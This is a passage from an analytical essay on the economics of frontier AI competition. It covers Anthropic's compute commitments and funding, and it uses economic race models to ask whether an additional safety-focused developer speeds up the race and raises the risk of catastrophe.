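The equation for N no longer includes the size of the market, so a larger market raises what each firm spends but doesn't change the number of firms. If γ is 4.5, for example, the market supports four firms. When buyers' spending rises from $100 billion to $400 billion, each firm's spending on quality rises from $6.25 billion to $25 billion, and there are still four firms. If the sunk cost had stayed at $6.25 billion, the larger market would have supported eight.

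In the same model, a firm that spends less than its rivals can lose money. Suppose that one of the four firms in the $100 billion market settles for quality 20% below its rivals'. It spends $2.3 billion, a little over a third of what each rival spends, but its profit before that cost falls by more than three-quarters, to $1.4 billion. It therefore loses about $0.9 billion, despite saving almost $4 billion. If its quality fell below two-thirds of its rivals', it would sell nothing.

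Frontier AI has some of the features the theory requires. A general-purpose model serves programmers, lawyers and call centres, so a developer can spread its R&D costs over a growing number of customers. Budgets have grown several-fold a year, and only five developers were operating at the largest scale at the end of 2025. But the record is short, and the theory describes a settled market in which firms cover their costs, whereas frontier AI is still unsettled and its firms do not yet cover theirs. Unlike R&D spending, inference spending rises with use, although it too becomes a sunk cost once a firm signs a long contract.

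Sutton made an important exception for markets where buyers want very different things and research on one product does little for another. Many smaller firms can survive in such markets, which might include those for specialist coding or medical models. Several firms can also stay in business at once under Sutton's theory, whereas in economists' contest models the prize goes mainly to the winner. The theory implies only that firms selling similar products must spend similar amounts on them.

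### The arithmetic of keeping up

Suppose a rival spends $10 billion on compute this year and increases its budget 3.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of frontier training costs. A firm that wants to match it needs

$$10 \times 3.5 = 35 \quad\text{and then}\quad 35 \times 3.5 = 122.5$$

billion dollars in the next two years. A firm that stays at $10 billion has 29% of its rival's budget after one year and 8% after two. Even doubling the budget every year, which would be remarkable in most industries, leaves the firm with a third of its rival's budget after two years and less than a fifth after three.

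Company budgets need not grow at the same rate as training costs. At the threefold rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, the second-year bill would be $90 billion, and at Anthropic's fourfold rate it would be $160 billion. If a third to a half of the leader's compute is enough, the second-year bill in the original example drops to between $41 billion and $61 billion, still at least four times the firm's initial spending.

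Spending less than a rival by staying some months behind it is much cheaper. A firm that always spends what its rival spent a year earlier pays 29% as much as the rival, and one that follows six months behind pays 53%. But a product six months behind is roughly as old as the models that now bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The further behind a firm stays, the more it saves, but the harder it is to sell its product at a good price.

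Growth at this rate can't last, because after four years the rival in the example would be spending $1.5 trillion a year. Budgets will eventually have to grow more slowly, and a developer that orders capacity a year or more ahead may not foresee when that will happen.

### The danger of buying too much

Ordering too much computing capacity can hurt a developer more than ordering too little. Under a non-cancellable commitment, the developer must pay for the capacity over several years even if it goes unused. Tom's Hardware reviewed each of the contracts in Anthropic's October prospectus.

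| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
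| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in cases such as breach or missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. It has to book much of this capacity before anyone knows how much customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

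The near-term bills look manageable. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. That would exceed Anthropic's revenue if sales stayed at their third-quarter level, an annual rate of about $68 billion. Compute took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and keeping it at that share would require about $129 billion in sales over the year, nearly double the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic's revenue has recently been growing much faster than that would require, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing.

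The later years are riskier. The five largest contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's compute spending has already begun to grow faster than its revenue. The company took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, but only about $1.70 in the third.

Suppliers and lenders carry part of the risk. In October four financial firms agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. A developer with spare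 chips can try to rent them out, but that works badly if demand has fallen across the industry.

A developer has good reasons to order less capacity than it hopes to need, but its rivals' orders pressure it to order more. If it has too little, it will certainly lose growth, whereas having too much is a problem only if the boom slows.

### How much slack a developer has

Falling prices are one reason to doubt that spending more always pays. The price of processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Safak. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April.

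Most of the volume on Vercel went to cheap models, but Anthropic, one of the leaders, still collected nearly two-thirds of what customers spent. A firm that saves on R&D and falls behind would have to sell at the low prices that open-weight models set, which leave little margin to pay for catching up. Falling prices reduce the profit from matching the leaders, but falling behind may be even less profitable.

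Leads also disappear quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", with Google planning to raise $80 billion for expansion. The leaders also sell to firms that copy them. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and according to Mint, these probably include AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. Since heavy spending buys only a short lead, a firm that falls behind can recover if it has enough money and compute to try again, but an entrant with one round of funding might not.

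Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to help improve later ones. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though he gave no amounts. These delays suggest that a leading developer need not train each model as early as it could. They don't show that it could spend much less, because Anthropic still has to pay for its reserved compute and can use it to serve customers in the meantime. OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, so Anthropic probably risked less by waiting.

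The most striking evidence against the loop is SpaceXAI. It had the least compute of the five largest developers at the end of 2025, then leased a large part of it to a competitor. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists the deal as covering both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, at up to $45 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion by October, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Those payments would total about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic probably spent on all its compute in 2026.

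SpaceXAI rented its chips to Anthropic, so not every developer has to use all the compute it can get. The decision suggests that the chips were worth more to Anthropic, which had customers waiting, than to SpaceXAI, which had fewer. SpaceXAI had built capacity early, but that wasn't enough to win those customers. It is still in the race. It is training a large model with Cursor, and from early 2027 it can take the capacity back on 90 days' notice. A new developer could also rent SpaceXAI's chips instead of paying to build data centres, but it would have to outbid Anthropic.

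## What an additional competitor does in economic models of a race

A new developer competes for chips, staff and customers, and its rivals may respond by spending more, spending less or taking fewer precautions. Economists study these responses with contest models, in which every firm pays for its effort whether or not it wins. In most of these models, an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous. The size of the increase depends on what the firms know about each other, where the newcomer's money comes from and how many firms are already competing.

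### The simplest contest

In the contest named after the economist Gordon Tullock, N equal firms compete for a prize worth V. Firm i spends x_i, and its chance of winning is its share of everything the firms spend:

$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1 + \dots + x_N}$$

Each firm raises its spending until another dollar would add exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. Once every firm has done this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can gain by changing its own choice alone. Spending is then

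$$x = \frac{V(N-1)}{N^2} \text{ for each firm}, \qquad \frac{V(N-1)}{N} \text{ for all of them together.}$$

For a prize of 100:

| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 6 | 13.9 | 83.3 | 2.8 |

When a third firm enters this contest, each incumbent cuts its spending from 25 to 22.2, because an extra dollar now buys less extra chance of winning. This is the opposite of the response assumed in premise (2) of the case against entering, that rivals meet a new threat with larger budgets. Total spending still rises, because the newcomer spends 22.2 while the incumbents together cut only 5.6. A sixth firm adds just 3.3 to the total.

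These results depend on the strong assumptions that the prize has a fixed size, the firms are equally good, each can raise whatever it wants to spend, and all choose their budgets once, at the same time. Being outspent also hurts a firm fairly little, since a firm that spends half as much as its rival still wins a third of the time. If the formula raised each firm's spending to the power 1.5, so that a lead in spending counted for more, each firm would spend 1.5 times as much, and three firms would together spend as much as the prize is worth.

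The speed of the frontier depends on the best single model, so higher total spending does not necessarily make it faster. If firms learn nothing from each other, three budgets of 22.2 may produce a slower frontier than two budgets of 25. Total spending matters more when methods leak quickly between firms. The contest model also leaves out danger, because firms in it can only gain or lose money.

### Letting teams cut corners

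*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds danger to the race in a simple way. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

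A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability affects who wins, compared with skimping on safety. When μ is small, even a weak team can win by being reckless.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

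$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

as long as this is below 1. Another team lowers everyone's safety, because each team now wins less often and so has less to lose from recklessness. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With that much safety, the runner-up would have to take too much risk to overtake it. Putting enmity at 0.5 in the three sets of formulas gives these chances of disaster:

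| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

Adding a third team raises the danger or leaves it at zero, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than recklessness does. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

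Frontier AI is probably closest to the bottom row. Developers don't know exactly what their rivals are training, but they release models every few months and outsiders test them immediately. On those formulas, with μ = 1, a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 72%. Opponents of entry would expect an increase, but this one is modest. The percentages mean little, since nobody has measured μ or e for real companies.

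Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams usually become less careful when they know more about each other's capabilities. But according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities reduces risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

Enmity offers a way to offset an extra competitor. In the no-information formula, safety depends on e multiplied by n, so a sixth team does no harm if enmity falls by a sixth at the same time. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied how a promise to share profits could lower it. Every firm pledges to donate a fraction τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This multiplies enmity by

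$$\lambda = \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_{wc}}$$

where e_wc measures how much firms dislike the causes that receive the money, on the same scale as enmity. Take a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, which gives a safety level of 0.375. If all firms pledge half their windfall and e_wc is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety rises to 0.6. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a newcomer can't bring this about alone. It also relies on the winner keeping its word when it may be powerful enough to ignore a court.

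### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Precautions in that model slow a firm down but require no spending. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone.

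Their main result is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both the industry's total speed and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe once it arrives. A simpler example shows why. Two firms split a pool of 90 equally. As in the Tullock contest, each firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. The winner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is proportional to its safety budget, and a firm gets nothing unless it wins safely. In equilibrium, each firm spends 15 of its 45 on speed and 30 on safety. If three firms split the same pool, each spends 12 of its 30 on speed and 18 on safety. Total spending on speed rises from 30 to 36, while the winner's safety budget falls by 40%.

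An additional competitor does damage partly through incentives and partly through duplication. Each firm spends a larger share of its money on speed because it has more rivals to beat. Three firms also run three separate safety programmes, and only the winner's protects anyone. Duplication would be a smaller problem if firms shared their safety research freely.

The result also depends on the pool of money being fixed, which may not hold for real AI firms. If the third firm in the example brought 45 of new money instead, each firm would spend 18 on speed and 27 on safety. Total speed would rise from 30 to 54, but the winner's safety budget would fall by only 10%. The main problem with entry is therefore added speed when the entrant brings new money, and weak safety programmes when the firms divide a fixed pool.

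Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only below a critical market size. Above that size, competition has made AGI so dangerous that reaching it has negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

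Suppose a safe winner gains 100, a catastrophe costs every firm 60, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. The expected value of winning the race is then 30 − 42 = −12. But a firm that leaves still has an expected loss of 42 if its departure doesn't change the risk, while one of three equal firms that stays has an expected loss of only 32. This calculation assumes premise (a), that the frontier advances anyway. Every firm can reason this way, and by doing so they keep one another in a race that all of them might prefer to end.

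In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on catastrophe risk reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can reduce that risk because the firms spend enough of them on safety. Dziuda therefore favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

Entry can help when the entrant is a public project that puts safety first. Such a project offers a safer route to AGI and, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, encourages private firms to be more cautious. The paper claims only that cautious public entry improves outcomes in some environments. A private firm can have a similar effect if it convincingly commits to moving slowly and investing more in safety, because its rivals then have less to fear from slowing down. A government project has the further advantage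 that it doesn't need to sell anything to pay for its next model.

### How much faster the race might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. His model covers a dangerous "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research throughout this period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

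Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn how to make each new level of capability safe, but it also exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer. In Gan's main calculation, the extra learning usually outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers risk.

A commercial prize rewards the firms that finish early. If firm n finishes after T_n months, its chance of winning is

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{e^{-\kappa T_1} + \dots + e^{-\kappa T_N}}$$

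The parameter κ sets how much a head start improves a firm's chance of winning. Gan uses 0.075 per month, at which a one-year lead multiplies a firm's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. A firm a year ahead of two rivals that are tied wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were tied.

Let M be the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H for a cumulative hazard H. Racing firms stop slowing down when M falls to the first of these levels, while firms under a common rule keep slowing until it falls to the second:

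$$\text{racing: } M = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi \qquad\qquad \text{common rule: } M = r$$

Here r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, and π is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half. With three firms, the racing level is 8.3% a month. The discount rate accounts for 0.25 points of this, and another 0.5 points arise because each firm counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Competition for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 points. Three racing firms therefore refuse further delay, even though one more month of delay by all three would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

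| Industry | Compute on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all firms | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing firms | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing firms | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing firms | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, each additional firm makes the others race harder, because there is one more rival to take the prize from and because each firm takes into account a smaller share of the danger. In the Tullock contest, by contrast, incumbents cut back when a newcomer arrived. Risk is a firm's only reason to limit capability research in Gan's model, because its goal doesn't include revenue from customers and so it has no budget to protect.

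In the comparison of 18 months with 69, Gan took the 18-month figure and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. He assumed that racing firms put half their compute into capability research, then fitted κ to produce the 18 months. As he acknowledges, this choice largely explains his finding that the contest supplies most of the pressure to race. The inputs are illustrative, and he presents none of them as a forecast.

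The results are very sensitive to the inputs. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the three-firm risk from 75% to 49%, and making it twice as decisive raises the risk to 81%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. With a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes firms choose the assumed 50%. The 69 months also represent a near halt in capability research while the number of chips keeps growing, a restriction no industry has come close to accepting. The version limited to 12 months of delay more realistically shows what a rule might achieve.

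The effect of an additional firm depends on how many are already racing. Gan fitted his contest to three firms, and the third raises the racing level of M from 5.0% to 8.3%, or by two-thirds. A newcomer in 2026 would face five firms. If one instead sets κ so that five firms choose 50%, keeping the prize at three times each firm's other value, a sixth raises the level from 8.3% to about 9.3%, or by about 12%.

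Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger stays the same when more firms develop at a given pace. If each firm instead adds its own danger, firms may put a smaller share of compute into research as their number grows. In his calculations, total risk still rose with every additional firm from one to five under this alternative assumption.

Firms respond to better safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of its benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 63% if firms keep their original pace. But racing firms then raise their capability research to 61% of compute, which brings the risk back up to 66%. So if a firm's main contribution is to make AI safer for everyone, competitors may use part of the gain to go faster.

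### When firms watch and respond

In the models so far, each firm makes one choice and sticks to it, but real developers observe each other's releases and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises over time as knowledge improves. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

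Two such firms can sometimes slow down together without a government making them. When they are level and only slightly above the threshold, both pause and wait for safety to catch up. If they are far above it, both race. In Gan's summary, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. Gan adds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain. Faster safety progress does not remove the danger of a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as development. The model has only two firms, so it does not show whether a third would break their restraint. But restraint depends on each firm seeing what the other does, and two rivals are harder to watch than one.

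David Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the paper's model, firms stop racing only if they bear the harm from ruin themselves, and Tan calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile. A newcomer changes little in such a race unless it makes its rivals bear more of that harm.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position. Falling behind was what pushed them towards unsafe choices. Company boards may behave differently from people playing a game, but the result fits Armstrong and colleagues' private-information case, in which weak teams gamble. It also suggests that new entrants, because they start behind, may be drawn to unsafe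 development.

Competition can also produce too few entrants. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model firms deciding when to deploy AI systems. The rewards of moving first can make firms deploy too early, especially when their systems share the same technology. But firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experience, and if many wait, too few enter. An extra firm is valuable in such a market because others learn from what it tries. That benefit is larger for ordinary faults, which a firm can find and fix, than for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

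### Backing one developer

Investors and chip suppliers who finance a safety-focused firm are in effect subsidising one competitor. Jensen and colleagues asked when that makes a race safer. Each firm in their model buys compute and divides it between performance p and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the Tullock contest. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

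$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

where X_s is the compute it spends on safety and A is how productive safety work is. The exponent α measures how well safety improves with more compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Performance grows with the compute spent on it raised to the power β.

A firm that doubles all its compute multiplies its odds of safety by 2^(α−θβ). With α and β at 0.5, those odds fall by 29% if θ is 2 and rise if θ is below 1. Cheaper compute for everyone therefore makes a race between equal firms more dangerous when safety is hard to maintain as capability grows, and safer when it isn't.

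A small subsidy to a single firm may lower safety by intensifying the race. A large enough subsidy raises safety to any desired level, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured firm can spend its subsidised compute on safety. This second result assumes that performance has no value except for winning. A firm that earned more from every improvement, as AI developers do, would have a reason to keep improving performance after its rivals had given up.

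Subsidizing the more careful firm is often the wrong choice in this model. Suppose firms differ in how hard they believe safety is to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidizing the firm that thinks safety is harder works better than subsidizing its rival if their beliefs differ enormously. If that firm is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often reduces safety.

If the careful firm is instead the one that would suffer more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful firm. That firm has less reason to cut corners once it is comfortably ahead, and the careful firm keeps its precautions even when it is behind. Subsidising the careful firm makes its rival cut more corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and did not prove these results in general. They also fixed the number of firms, so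 they compared ways of funding existing competitors and did not study entry.

### When the newcomer is more careful

A newcomer that takes more precautions than its rivals also competes less hard, which limits the harm it does but makes it less likely to win. In the Tullock contest with a prize of 100, if a third firm spends a dollar on safety for every two it spends on competing, competing costs it 1.5 times as much as it costs the incumbents. Total spending on the race itself then rises from 50 to 57 instead of 67, and the newcomer has a 14% chance of winning. If it matched every dollar of competition with a dollar of safety, it would not compete at all.

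In the no-information case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ and e equal to 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster, and adding a third team like them raises it to 67%. If the third team instead takes full precautions whatever happens, solving the game again gives it a 4% chance of winning and leaves the chance of disaster almost exactly where it was with two teams, at 50%.

In the example where firms divide their resources between speed and safety, the outcome depends on where the careful firm gets its money. Suppose the careful firm puts only a tenth of its budget into speed. The chance of a safe outcome is proportional to the winner's safety budget, so the last column below measures how safe the race is.

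| Third firm | Total spending on speed | Average safety budget behind the winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary, takes a third of the pool | 36 | 18 |
| Careful, takes a third of the pool | 25 | 20 |
| Ordinary, brings new money | 54 | 27 |
| Careful, brings new money | 37 | 30 |

The incumbents respond to a careful rival here. When it takes part of the fixed pool, each incumbent spends 10.8 on speed instead of the 12 it would spend against an ordinary newcomer. But this gain is small compared with the loss from splitting the pool. The careful firm wins only 12% of the time, so most of the money it took from the incumbents does not improve safety. If it brings new money instead, its entry leaves safety unchanged and still makes the race somewhat faster.

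Gan's figures fit the same pattern, with a 53% risk for two racing firms and 75% for three. If one of the three holds its research to the very low level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is only 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to everyone. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no limit on speed. With a careful third firm, the industry is about as dangerous as it was with two. The remaining difference comes mostly from Gan's assumption that each firm takes into account a third of the danger when there are three firms, and half when there are two.

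When one firm slows down, its rivals may be less likely to slow down too if the industry is crowded. In Gan's model with N firms, if one slows down slightly, the others do the same only when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each firm keeps whether or not it wins. Otherwise they speed up. The prize must be more than three times that value with three firms, and more than 24 times with six. When one firm holds back, a rival's odds of winning improve. This gives the rival more to lose in a catastrophe but also more to gain from racing, and the second effect tends to be stronger when there are many firms.

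A careful newcomer can therefore make a race much safer if it gets rivals to respond by more than these small amounts, which requires them to believe in its restraint and be able to check it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause together because each sees what the other is doing, and pausing is easier if they care about harm to society as well as to themselves. But a firm that cares deeply cannot sustain a joint pause with a rival that doesn't respond. In Gan's model, racing firms would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead, but a single firm publishing alone would not have this effect.

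The other way is to lead. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take full precautions if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between teams. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. Jensen and colleagues' very large subsidy works the same way. A careful leader is more likely to use its lead for safety.

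But a new firm starts without a lead and has to overtake several rich companies to get one. Until then, it either competes as hard as they do and adds to the danger, or holds back and probably never catches up. Racing does harm immediately, well before any benefit from the firm's caution, which comes only if it wins. An established leader such as Anthropic has already done much of that early harm, so in these models it has a better reason to stay in the race than a similar firm has to enter it.

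## Whether a new firm adds to total spending or takes a share of it

In the economic models, a newcomer that brings new money speeds up a race much more than one that takes its share from a fixed pool. Whether a real firm adds to total spending depends on the counterfactual, meaning where its money, chips and staff would have gone if nobody had founded it. Both sides of the dispute rely on a version of this counterfactual. Premise (2), that another competitor speeds everyone up, is strongest if most of those resources would have stayed out of the race, while premise (a), that the frontier advances anyway, is strongest if rivals would have used them.

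The effect on total frontier spending is

$$\Delta = x(1 - d) + r$$

where x is what the new firm spends, d is the fraction that other frontier developers would otherwise have spent, and r is the change in rivals' budgets in response to the newcomer. If a firm spends $10 billion, of which $4 billion would have gone to its rivals, and the rivals add $1 billion to keep up, total spending rises by $7 billion. If $9 billion would have gone to its rivals and they cut their budgets by a further $1 billion, the total stays the same. Nobody has measured d or r for a real firm, but there is some evidence about each input.

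### Capital

Anthropic's earliest investors would probably not have funded its rivals instead. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who fears that AI could end humanity, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Other participants included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, according to the EA Forum. Tallinn had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but never put money into the company, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites a CNBC report that he didn't expect to make a profit on Anthropic. However, he had been an early backer of DeepMind, so he was not opposed to funding AI developers.

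Tallinn had doubts about the investment. He told Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused firm but that creating one was also "proliferation". He defends the investment by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had refused, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and to spend his profits on AI safety.

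Critics answer that early investors supply more than cash. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that Anthropic could have lost much of its support if Tallinn, Moskovitz and the wider community of people worried about AI had refused to back it. Investing also signals approval and makes it harder to criticise the firm later. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also worries about AI, turned down a chance to invest partly for that reason. Tallinn grants that investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Ellen largely agrees with Tallinn about the money, accepting that venture capitalists would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars anyway.

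Later investors' behaviour supports Tallinn's claim. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million funding round for Anthropic in May 2023, and Spark's share was its largest investment ever. She told Forbes that it was a leap of faith, "but this was the team that built GPT-3".

But this defends the investors better than the founders. If money follows a famous team, one investor's refusal changes little, whereas the team's decision to start a company may attract a lot of money that would have gone elsewhere. Nothing suggests that Spark would otherwise have invested in OpenAI. In *Cultivating uncertainty* (2026), the investment firm Baillie Gifford gives Anthropic's culture and its founder's "safety-first approach" as reasons for investing. An investor's own publicity is weak evidence of its motives, and the same article praises Anthropic's revenue growth. Still, a safety-focused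 firm may attract some money that its rivals could not.

Tallinn also concedes that the criticism is fair if people who reason alike should judge their shared policy rather than each person's choice. His policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety resembled Moskovitz's. One investor's refusal might have changed nothing, but refusals by all such investors and the engineers who trusted them could have mattered.

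Money from investors who cared about safety soon became a small part of the total. Tallinn invested about $60 million in all and owned an estimated 1.15% of Anthropic when it listed, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. He told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu in 2026 that individual shareholders had less and less influence as Anthropic grew. Anthropic expected to keep $117 billion from its share sales in November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), about a thousand times what its founding round raised.

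Some of that $117 billion replaced other funding. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the financing that Anthropic could still request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Google and Amazon among the investors, and both could also have spent the money on their own models.

Money from public investors is more likely to be new to frontier AI. When they buy newly issued Anthropic shares, the money goes to Anthropic, which will spend much of it on compute. They could already buy existing shares in Google's parent Alphabet, in Meta or, since June, in SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, but that money goes to the shares' previous owners. Even an investor who sells Alphabet shares to buy new Anthropic shares therefore increases the money available for frontier AI, though heavy selling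 could make it more expensive for Alphabet to raise money.

Customers, however, have covered most of Anthropic's spending, and many of them would have bought from OpenAI or Google if Claude had not existed. Anthropic has probably taken more from its rivals in revenue than in any other way, although competition also lowers prices and brings in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing.

### Chips and power

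Over a few months, a new firm mainly bids up prices until another buyer gets less capacity, because suppliers need time to make more chips and to build data centres with enough electric power. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and the expansions it agreed with Amazon and Google in April 2026 will take several years to complete.

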